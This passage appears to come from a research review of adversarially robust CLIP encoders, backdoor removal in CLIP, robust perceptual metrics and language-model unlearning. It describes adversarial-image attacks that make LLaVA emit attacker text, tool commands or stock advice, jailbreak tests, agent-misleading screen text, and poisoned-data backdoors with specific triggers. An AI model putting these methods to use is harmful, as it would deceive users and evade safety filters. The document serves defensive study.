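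| Encoder | LLaVA, clean | LLaVA, 4/255 | Zero-shot, clean | Zero-shot, 4/255 | POPE, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 76.2 | 1.0 | 73.1 | 0.0 | 84.5 |
| TeCoA² | 61.6 | 19.0 | 60.0 | 27.0 | 75.9 |
| FARE² | 71.1 | 20.1 | 67.0 | 20.5 | 80.8 |
| TeCoA⁴ | 55.2 | 24.0 | 54.2 | 31.9 | 72.2 |
| FARE⁴ | 65.0 | 26.3 | 61.1 | 32.4 | 76.3 |

The LLaVA columns average CIDEr scores with percentages of correct answers, so the averages can be used to rank the encoders but have no unit. With FARE⁴, LLaVA's caption score on COCO fell from 102.4 to 40.9 under attack. Its accuracy on VQAv2, a question-answering dataset, fell from 68.3% to 30.5%, so an attacker who only wants wrong answers still gets them most of the time.

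FARE's clearest advantage over TeCoA is on unaltered images. In zero-shot classification under attack at 4/255, FARE⁴ leads by half a percentage point, almost entirely because of PCAM, a set of tissue images with two classes. FARE⁴ scores about 50% on PCAM with or without an attack, which is no better than guessing. Without PCAM, the two encoders are nearly equal, at 31.0% and 30.9%.

FARE⁴ loses 12 points of zero-shot accuracy compared with the original CLIP. The loss varies widely, with accuracy falling from 62.6% to 18.3% on satellite images but only from 93.2% to 87.1% on pictures of pets. LLaVA also gets worse at reading text in pictures with FARE⁴, and its accuracy on the TextVQA dataset falls from 37.1% to 27.6%. Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025) found in *Robust-LLaVA* that LLaVA's caption score dropped by 84% with FARE⁴, but by only 14% with the original CLIP, as simulated fog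 went from its mildest to its heaviest level.

In the jailbreak test, Schlarmann and colleagues paired 40 harmful prompts with images altered at a strength of 64/255. LLaVA complied with 36 prompts when it used CLIP and 23 when it used FARE⁴. With unaltered images, it complied with 12 and 13 respectively, so the robust encoder reduced the attack's effect but didn't lower compliance when there was no attack. They call the test preliminary and warn that it may overstate robustness.

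### How far the claim about stealth attacks holds

Schlarmann and colleagues write in their abstract that stealth attacks by third parties are "no longer possible" once their encoder replaces the original. They tested this with six target texts, including advice to sell stocks, a suspicious link and a command for an email tool. For each text, they altered 25 images using 10,000 attack iterations and counted an attack as successful if LLaVA's answer contained the exact text. All 150 attacks on the original CLIP succeeded, even at 2/255. No attack succeeded against FARE⁴ at 2/255 or 4/255. None succeeded against FARE² at 2/255 either, but three (2.0%) did at 4/255.

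This is a large improvement, but 150 failures are still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2%. An attacker can try many images in private and post only those that work, so even a low rate could matter. The strict criterion also counts partial successes as failures. In one attack with the stock-market text, LLaVA with FARE⁴ didn't output the attacker's sentence, but it described a skier on a snowy hill as a man in front of a computer screen.

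In the transfer test, LLaVA with FARE⁴ scored 108.8 on images altered to mislead OpenFlamingo, about as well as on unaltered ones. This test is less demanding because the images were made to attack the original CLIP, and an attacker who knew about the replacement could target FARE directly.

Other groups then attacked FARE⁴ at larger radii. Malik, Shamshad and colleagues succeeded in 12% of 75 attempts at 8/255. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, succeeded in one of 60 attempts at 8/255 with half as many iterations, and in 65% at 16/255. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, retrained FARE⁴ for 336 × 336 pixel images and found that targeted attacks at 8/255 largely succeeded. The larger images gave the attacker 2.25 times as many values to change, which may partly explain the higher success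 rate at this radius.

Whether these attacks still count as stealthy depends on the viewer. Schlarmann and colleagues thought that an attentive viewer might notice a perturbation of 4/255. Two years later, *Visual Memory Injection Attacks for Multi-Turn Conversations* (Schlarmann and Hein, 2026) described perturbations of 8/255 as imperceptible. By that standard, the abstract's claim is too broad. The experiments support the narrower claim that FARE⁴ stopped attackers from dictating LLaVA's exact words at radii up to 4/255.

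### Later defences

Some later methods briefly fine-tune CLIP, as FARE does, but change what the encoder learns from. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen, 2025) adds detailed image captions to FARE's loss, so that the training attacks also push an image away from its description. For the smaller ViT-B/16 encoder, this raised average zero-shot robust accuracy at 4/255 from 22.4% to 25.8%. For ViT-L/14, the size used in LLaVA, it raised clean accuracy from 54.5% to 57.2% but lowered robust accuracy from 25.5% to 24.7%. PCAM distorts this robust accuracy comparison too, because FARE scores 48.0% on it with and without an attack. On the other 11 datasets, the caption method has slightly higher robust accuracy, at 24.3% compared with 23.5%.

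*Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) trains on attacked web images and their accompanying texts instead of using ImageNet labels. *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (2026) starts from TeCoA and FARE, training several robust encoders together and aligning their embeddings. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) reports small improvements over FARE at a perturbation size of 8/255, with gains of 1.8 CIDEr points in captioning and 1.4 percentage points in question answering.

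Adversarial training on web-scale data has brought much larger gains. Wang, Xie and colleagues trained a CLIP model adversarially from scratch. With its encoder, LLaVA scored 100.1 on COCO captioning under attack at 4/255, compared with 52.8 with FARE⁴, and 120.1 on unaltered images, compared with 106.8. But their encoder was larger and processed about 5.8 billion training samples, more than 2,000 times as many as FARE.

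Malik, Naseer and Khan tested a web-scale robust encoder with the same ViT-L/14 architecture as FARE, so the two did not differ in size. Under their strongest attack at 8/255, LLaVA's average caption score was 41.6 with this encoder and 13.0 with FARE⁴, and its question-answering accuracy was 25.9% and 14.2%, respectively. They argue that staying close to CLIP's embedding puts a "hard ceiling" on FARE's robustness.

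Their experiments don't isolate that cause, because the better encoder also had far more adversarial training. They also tested a ViT-B/16 trained adversarially on ImageNet alone, without training it to match CLIP's embedding. It did worse than FARE⁴, scoring 7.3 on captioning and 10.1% on question answering. That model is smaller, but the result suggests that no longer matching CLIP's embedding doesn't help much without large-scale training on images and texts. FARE still needs less compute, and it works without retraining the rest of the LVLM.

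The newer work also supports the decision to start with the encoder. When Malik, Naseer and Khan adversarially trained LLaVA with the original CLIP encoder, its caption score on unaltered images fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and their strongest attack still reduced the score to zero. Wang, Xie and colleagues saw a similar failure. With a robust encoder, the same kind of training helped a little, raising the caption score under attack from 41.6 to 43.5 and question-answering accuracy from 25.9% to 30.2%.

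Another defence, which takes less compute, adds random noise to each image before LLaVA processes it. Malik, Naseer and Khan found that this made LLaVA with the original CLIP about as robust as models with robust encoders, even when the attack averaged over many noisy copies of each image. They caution that the gain doesn't extend to fully adaptive attacks.

### Newer models and agents

The argument that one robust encoder can protect many systems was strongest when LVLMs kept CLIP frozen. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) still describes CLIP as the encoder in most large vision-language models, but relies on a source from 2024. Schlarmann and colleagues already noted that newer LVLMs fine-tune their encoders. A robust copy of the original CLIP can't simply replace a fine-tuned encoder, because the rest of the model has adapted to different embeddings. They suggest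 running FARE on the finished LVLM's encoder instead. This would still take little compute, but it would have to be done separately for each model, and they didn't test the idea.

Some models now combine several encoders, and one non-robust encoder can undo most of the protection a robust one provides. When Malik, Shamshad and colleagues gave LLaVA both a robust encoder and the original CLIP, its COCO caption score under attack at 4/255 was 18.1, compared with 93.2 when it used the robust encoder alone.

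Models newer than those in the 2024 experiments are also vulnerable to attacks by third parties. Schlarmann and Hein altered images so that Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 behaved normally until the user raised a chosen topic, such as which stock to buy. The model then gave the attacker's recommendation, in some cases after more than 25 unrelated turns. Images made for Qwen3-VL worked about as well on two models that other developers had fine-tuned from it. Models with a shared component can therefore still share its weakness, though here that component is a whole base model. The attack requires access to the base model's weights, and Schlarmann and Hein leave open the problem of attacking models that are available only through an online interface.

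Attackers can also target agents that read screens by placing misleading instructions in a web page's visible content. FARE isn't designed to stop this, because it trains the encoder to ignore small changes to pixel values while preserving CLIP's response to what a picture visibly contains, including any writing. FARE⁴ blocked the email command on all 25 images in the 2024 test, but that command was hidden in a perturbation.

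The closest available evidence on visible text comes from a jailbreak test by Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, in which the images displayed harmful text. The attack succeeded in 62.4% of cases with CLIP, 55.9% with FARE⁴ and 45.4% with the team's best web-scale encoder. The test used LLaVA as a chatbot and measured harmful answers, so it can't show how often a screen-reading agent would obey a planted instruction.

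Hidden attacks may also come to resemble visible ones as encoders become more robust. Wang, Xie and colleagues noticed that perturbations of 16/255 against their most robust models began to show fragments of the target text. FARE doesn't protect against attacks on typed input, which Abad Rocamora and colleagues later addressed by training CLIP's text encoder.

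## Late 2024 to 2026: backdoor removal, image similarity and text input

A backdoor attack alters a model's training data, whereas the attacks described so far alter an input to a finished model. The attacker adds a fixed pattern, the trigger, to some training images and gives them captions that name a target, such as "an image of a banana". The trained model behaves normally on ordinary pictures but labels any picture containing the trigger as a banana.

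CLIP is an easy target for poisoning because its training pairs come from the web and are too numerous to check. Large image-text datasets are often lists of links, so whoever controls a linked page controls the picture that a later download fetches. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker could take over part of one such dataset, LAION-400M, at low cost. According to earlier work cited in *Perturb and Recover* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2024), poisoning one pair in 10,000 can be enough to plant a backdoor. Because retraining CLIP from scratch would be very expensive, Singh, Croce and Hein try to clean a poisoned model by fine-tuning it on a small set of clean pairs.

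### Why distorting the images misses simple triggers

CleanCLIP, a 2023 method, also cleans a backdoored model by fine-tuning it. It adds a term to the usual CLIP loss that pulls each image's embedding towards that of a heavily distorted copy, and each caption's embedding towards that of an altered copy. The model then learns about images and texts partly independently, which should break the link between the trigger and the target caption. RoCLIP, from the same year, periodically trains the model on distorted images paired with captions from a changing pool.

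Singh and two colleagues suspected that these methods had passed their tests because of the triggers the tests used. The standard BadNet attack pastes a small patch of random noise into the picture, and Blended mixes noise into the whole picture at 20% strength. CleanCLIP and RoCLIP probably also apply random noise as one of their distortions. The researchers therefore replaced the noise with coloured stripes one pixel wide, faint triangles, or the word "Watermarked" in red.

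A control experiment supports this explanation for CleanCLIP. Adding stripes to its distortions cut the success rate of an overlaid-stripe trigger from 61.8% to 0.1%. The text trigger's rate only fell from 42.4% to 34.6%, and a defender can't add every possible pattern. RoCLIP fits the explanation less well, since it failed on the ordinary noise patch and removed most of the overlaid-stripe backdoor. It was also at a disadvantage because it was designed for training from scratch on poisoned data, and Singh and colleagues had to adapt it to fine-tuning.

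### PAR: pushing the model away from its poisoned state

Perturb and Recover (PAR) makes no assumption about the trigger. It forces both encoders away from their poisoned state while the ordinary CLIP loss keeps them useful:

L_PAR = L_CLIP − ½ · ( [S_image ≤ τ] · S_image + [S_text ≤ τ] · S_text )

S_image = average of ‖φ(x) − φ_P(x)‖₂² = 2 − 2 · average of cos(φ(x), φ_P(x))

Here φ is the image encoder being cleaned, and φ_P is a frozen copy of the poisoned image encoder. Both encoders' embeddings are scaled to length one. S_text is the same quantity for the text encoder. Each square bracket equals 1 while its condition holds and 0 otherwise.

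At the start, the two encoders are identical and S_image is zero. When the average cosine similarity drops to 0.9, S_image is 2 − 1.8 = 0.2. Because the loss subtracts this distance, training increases it until it passes the threshold τ. Singh and colleagues set τ to 2.15, which corresponds to an average cosine of −0.075, so the new embeddings end up at slightly more than a right angle to the old ones. After that, only the CLIP loss applies, except when a batch's distance falls back below the threshold. Zero-shot classification can still work after such a large change because it depends only on the angles between image and text embeddings, and both encoders can move together.

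This is nearly the reverse of FARE, which minimises the squared distance to a reference model. FARE is based on the assumption that the original embeddings are right for unaltered images, whereas PAR allows for the possibility that the reference is contaminated. A FARE encoder therefore fits into an existing LVLM, but an encoder cleaned with PAR produces vectors that the language model has never received, so the connection between them would probably need retraining.

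For the main experiments, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's CLIP on 400,000 image-caption pairs, 2,000 of them poisoned, and then cleaned it with 250,000 other pairs. The table shows results for the version with a ResNet-50 image encoder. Each cell gives the percentage accuracy on unaltered ImageNet images, then the percentage of images containing the trigger that the model labelled "banana".

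| Trigger | Poisoned CLIP | RoCLIP | CleanCLIP | PAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise patch | 57.5 / 99.2 | 47.4 / 75.1 | 53.0 / 14.5 | 53.3 / 6.3 |
| Striped patch | 57.6 / 99.8 | 48.2 / 82.0 | 53.0 / 62.3 | 53.0 / 42.4 |
| Overlaid noise | 57.7 / 99.4 | 47.9 / 1.5 | 53.4 / 19.5 | 53.6 / 0.0 |
| Overlaid stripes | 57.6 / 95.6 | 47.9 / 7.0 | 53.1 / 61.8 | 53.5 / 0.1 |
| Overlaid triangles | 57.4 / 85.7 | 47.2 / 37.1 | 52.9 / 48.7 | 52.9 / 10.3 |
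| Overlaid text | 56.9 / 95.6 | 47.2 / 59.1 | 53.3 / 42.4 | 53.4 / 18.1 |

PAR weakens every backdoor more than CleanCLIP does at about the same accuracy, but the striped patch still works on about 40% of images. Some of PAR's advantage comes from a different learning-rate schedule. With CleanCLIP's schedule, the striped patch still worked on 51.5% of images after PAR, and the overlaid stripes on 25.4%. The new loss therefore accounts for most of the gain on overlaid stripes but only about half on the striped patch.

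The results vary with the encoder. On ViT-L/14, PAR cut the striped patch's success rate to zero, while CleanCLIP left it at 84.5%. However, PAR lowered accuracy from 73.5% to 65.8%, compared with 68.7% for CleanCLIP. On ViT-B/32, PAR hardly affected the triangle trigger in caption retrieval, and the target caption still appeared among the top five results for 91.5% of triggered images.

Cleaning with PAR also lowered the accuracy of an unpoisoned ResNet-50 CLIP from 59.6% to 54.3%. A user who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor may therefore lose about five points of accuracy for no benefit.

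### How much clean data PAR needs

The 250,000 clean pairs are only 1/1,600 of the data behind OpenAI's CLIP, but someone has to check that they are clean. With 50,000 pairs, PAR still reduced the success rate of the overlaid stripes to 13.4%, but that of the striped patch stayed at 76.8%. PAR tolerates a few poisoned images. With 50 among the 250,000, the overlaid stripes' success rate fell to 10.7%, compared with 0.1% when all the pairs were clean.

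Singh and colleagues avoided the problem by cleaning ViT-B/32 with synthetic data, using captions and pictures from SynthCLIP, a dataset made with text-to-image models. For the striped patch, the attack success rate was 15.9% after cleaning with 250,000 synthetic pairs, compared with 50.1% for the same number of real pairs, and 3.7% with 500,000 synthetic pairs. ImageNet accuracy was 54.4% with real pairs, 50.0% with 250,000 synthetic pairs and 48.0% with 500,000. The lower accuracy doesn't fully explain the better cleaning, because when they raised the threshold with real data until accuracy fell to 52.3%, the attack still succeeded 40.6% of the time.

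Nearly all of these backdoors came from fine-tuning a clean CLIP on poisoned data. An attacker who poisons web data would plant them during the original training, where the model might learn them differently. Singh and colleagues tested PAR on one model trained from scratch on poisoned data, and it cut attack success from 91.3% to zero. But that model classified only 5.9% of ImageNet images correctly, so the result is weak evidence about a full-size CLIP. They also poisoned a cleaned model a second time to see whether PAR would return it to its first backdoored state. It didn't, but accuracy dropped to 48.2% after the second cleaning.

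### Later tests and detection

PAR ranked in the middle in an outside comparison. *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026) introduces a rival defence, CLIPGuard, and tests older ones on STL-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Established attacks succeeded 35.65% of the time on average after PAR, compared with 50.48% after CleanCLIP, 24.19% after CleanerCLIP and 23.48% after ABD. Singh and colleagues had left CleanerCLIP out of their own comparison because its code wasn't public, and ABD because they thought it required knowing the trigger. CLIPGuard often brought the rate below 5%.

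Another approach is to filter out the poisoned pairs before training. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) reports that a blended trigger worked on 75.9% of images after ordinary CLIP training, 51.4% after RoCLIP and 0.6% after ordinary training on filtered data. The RoCLIP result also confirms the method's weakness outside the Tübingen group's experiments. But filtering requires the training data, which someone who downloads a finished model usually lacks.

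*CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model has a backdoor. Its main case is a company that pays a provider to adapt CLIP to the company's own classes. The provider leaves CLIP's encoders unchanged and hides the backdoor in a small added network. For each class, CLIP-Inspector computes a single perturbation, within 4/255, that pushes 1,000 unrelated images into that class. It flags the model if this is much easier for one class than for the others.

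CLIP-Inspector judged 47 of 50 models correctly, missing two of the 40 with backdoors and wrongly flagging one of the ten clean ones. Flagging every model would have scored 80%. Jindal and colleagues also repaired the models by fine-tuning them on correctly labelled images with the reconstructed trigger, which cut average attack success from 84.4% to 6.1% with no loss of accuracy. In a smaller test, CLIP-Inspector also detected poisoned image encoders, including ones with triangle and text triggers. Running a check of this kind before PAR could avoid the five-point loss on clean models, though none of these studies combined the two.

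### Robust encoders as a measure of image similarity

Singh's next paper on CLIP, *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann et al., 2025), returned to FARE and TeCoA encoders, this time to measure how similar two images look. Search engines, copyright checks and content filters need such a measure, called a perceptual metric. The paper, on which Singh is one of three equal first authors, uses the cosine similarity of the two image embeddings as the score. The corresponding distance is √(1 − similarity).

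To test agreement with people, they use datasets in which human judges saw a reference image and chose which of two others looked more like it. The metric is correct if it also rates the chosen image as more similar to the reference. NIGHTS contains synthetic images that differ in features such as pose, colour and number of objects, and BAPPS contains small photo patches with various distortions. The attacker perturbs the reference image to reverse the metric's choice.

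The table gives the percentage of choices that match the human ones. "Attacked" means under an attack with an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255. All the CLIP models use a ConvNeXt-B encoder, DreamSim combines three encoders, and LipSim is an earlier robust metric.

| Metric | Trained on NIGHTS | NIGHTS, clean | NIGHTS, attacked | BAPPS, clean | BAPPS, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | no | 87.2 | 0.0 | 68.2 | 0.0 |
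| CLIP with FARE | no | 90.6 | 74.3 | 74.0 | 19.0 |
| CLIP with TeCoA | no | 92.3 | 81.9 | 74.1 | 26.8 |
| LipSim | yes | 85.1 | 32.8 | 73.1 | 7.0 |
| DreamSim | yes | 96.2 | 0.5 | 73.1 | 0.0 |
| CLIP | yes | 95.4 | 0.0 | 71.2 | 0.0 |
| CLIP with FARE | yes | 95.3 | 85.6 | 74.9 | 30.2 |
| CLIP with TeCoA | yes | 95.0 | 87.2 | 74.7 | 29.2 |

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images, but here accuracy rose. The improvement on NIGHTS disappears once the encoders train on that dataset, and even before then it was small for DINO, an image encoder trained without text (90.2% to 90.9%). Robustness improved much more, but accuracy under attack on BAPPS is still only 19% to 30%. Guessing between two images would give about 50%, so the attacker still reverses most choices.

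Croce and colleagues hypothesize that adversarial training improves agreement with people by suppressing faint patterns that predict the right answer but mean nothing to a person. Ordinary encoders rely partly on these patterns, but an attacker can alter them invisibly, so adversarial training would favor features that have more to do with the content of the picture. Earlier studies had found that robust classifiers rely more on shape than on texture, as people do. The experiments establish only that agreement improves, and the paper leaves the explanation to future work.

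### Filtering sexual images

The practical test was a pornography filter that gives a new picture the label of the most similar image in a collection of 1,500, with 500 each labelled neutral, suggestive and pornographic. The attacker knows the encoder but not the labelled collection, and perturbs a pornographic picture at 8/255 to move its embedding towards those of 16 harmless pictures.

With the original CLIP, the filter recognised 91.6% of unaltered pornographic images and 4.2% of attacked ones. With DreamSim, it recognised only 5.4% of attacked images. With FARE, it recognised 92.2% of unaltered images and 75.0% of attacked ones. TeCoA had been the better perceptual metric, but with it the filter recognised only 79.0% of unaltered pornographic images. Croce and colleagues think FARE does better because it preserves more of CLIP's original features.

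They also attacked the detector that helped to remove 176 million images from LAION-5B, a dataset used to train many image models. Its detection rate for unsafe pictures fell from 99.6% to 28.2%, and to zero when the attacker knew the whole detector. Rejecting a picture if either this detector or the FARE filter flagged it kept the rate at 91.0% under the weaker attack, but lowered the share of harmless images accepted from 98.2% to 89.6%. An attacker who wanted to suppress someone else's pictures could also make the combined filter reject more than 90% of harmless images. Croce and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept.

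### What the embeddings reveal

Robust encoders also make it easier to see what an embedding contains. In feature inversion, Croce and colleagues start from a noisy grey image and change it step by step until its embedding matches that of a hidden picture. The result looks like noise with the original CLIP, but with a robust encoder it resembles the hidden picture, sometimes including small pieces of writing, although the embedding has only 640 numbers. Images from repeated runs differ mostly by small shifts or mirroring, which suggests that these differences have little effect on the metric.

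The evidence that CLIP memorised training data comes from inverting text embeddings. When the target was the embedding of the name of a famous painting or person, the optimised image showed recognisable features of the subject, which must have come from training. Reconstructing a picture from its own embedding isn't evidence of memorisation, because the embedding was computed from the picture. Inversion may also reveal more about a private photograph if its stored embedding comes from a robust encoder rather than a non-robust one, a drawback the paper doesn't discuss at length.

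### LEAF: a robust text encoder

Search engines, filters and image generators also use CLIP's text encoder, which FARE leaves unchanged. Abad Rocamora and colleagues extend FARE's objective to it in a method called LEAF:

L(ψ, S) = max_{d(S, S′) ≤ k} ‖ψ(S′) − ψ_Org(S)‖₂²

Here ψ is the new text encoder, ψ_Org is the original, S is a sentence and S′ is an altered version. The distance d counts inserted, deleted and replaced characters, and training allows one change (k = 1). Changing a single character can change the meaning, as when "cat" becomes "car", so the training attack is not allowed to create new English words. Without this rule, ImageNet accuracy fell to 65.5%, from 74.7% with FARE alone.

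Text can't be changed continuously, so the attack searches at random instead of following gradients, much as Sparse-RS does for pixels. It tries a space at 50 random positions and keeps the position that moves the embedding furthest. It then tries 50 random characters there and keeps the one that moves the embedding furthest. This takes about three seconds for 128 sentences, compared with 15 to 118 seconds for versions of an earlier attack, and the resulting encoder is almost as robust.

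For ViT-L/14, changing one character lowered accuracy on AG-News, a set of news items labeled by topic, from 74.4% to 44.7%. With a FARE image encoder and a LEAF text encoder, accuracy was 78.0% before the attack and 63.2% after. The pair kept 46.0% accuracy on ImageNet images attacked at 2/255, compared with 47.6% for FARE with the original text encoder. In image search, the share of queries that ranked the right picture first fell after two characters were changed, from 49.1% to 30.7% with the original CLIP and from 48.7% to 40.2% with the robust pair.

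Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained the two encoders separately and didn't test attacks that alter an image and a text together. They also left out attacks that replace whole words, since these often change the meaning. In *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, Tran and Rossetto (2025) altered 190 video-search queries and measured how much the ranking of about a million video frames changed. A larger LEAF encoder was among the most stable of seven models, especially for typing errors and punctuation, but paraphrasing queries or cutting them down to keywords still changed its results considerably. LEAF also doesn't protect chatbots such as LLaVA from harmful prompts, because their text goes to the language model without passing through CLIP's text encoder.

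### Unlearning in language models

In *Unlearning That Lasts*, Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) moved beyond vision to making a language model forget chosen facts. Their method, JensUn, trains the model to answer "No idea" to questions about those facts and to keep its original answers to others. It uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence for both goals, as the segmentation attacks did, because its small initial gradients prevent early damage to the model. A fact counts as forgotten only if the model fails on every paraphrase of the question. By this standard, JensUn reduced a three-billion-parameter Llama model's correct answers from 76% to zero, with little loss in general quality. Further training on related questions brought back 23% of the answers, but only 3% when the unlearning had run twice as long. Singh and colleagues tested models of up to eight billion parameters, using only single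 questions, so longer conversations might still recover some of the facts.
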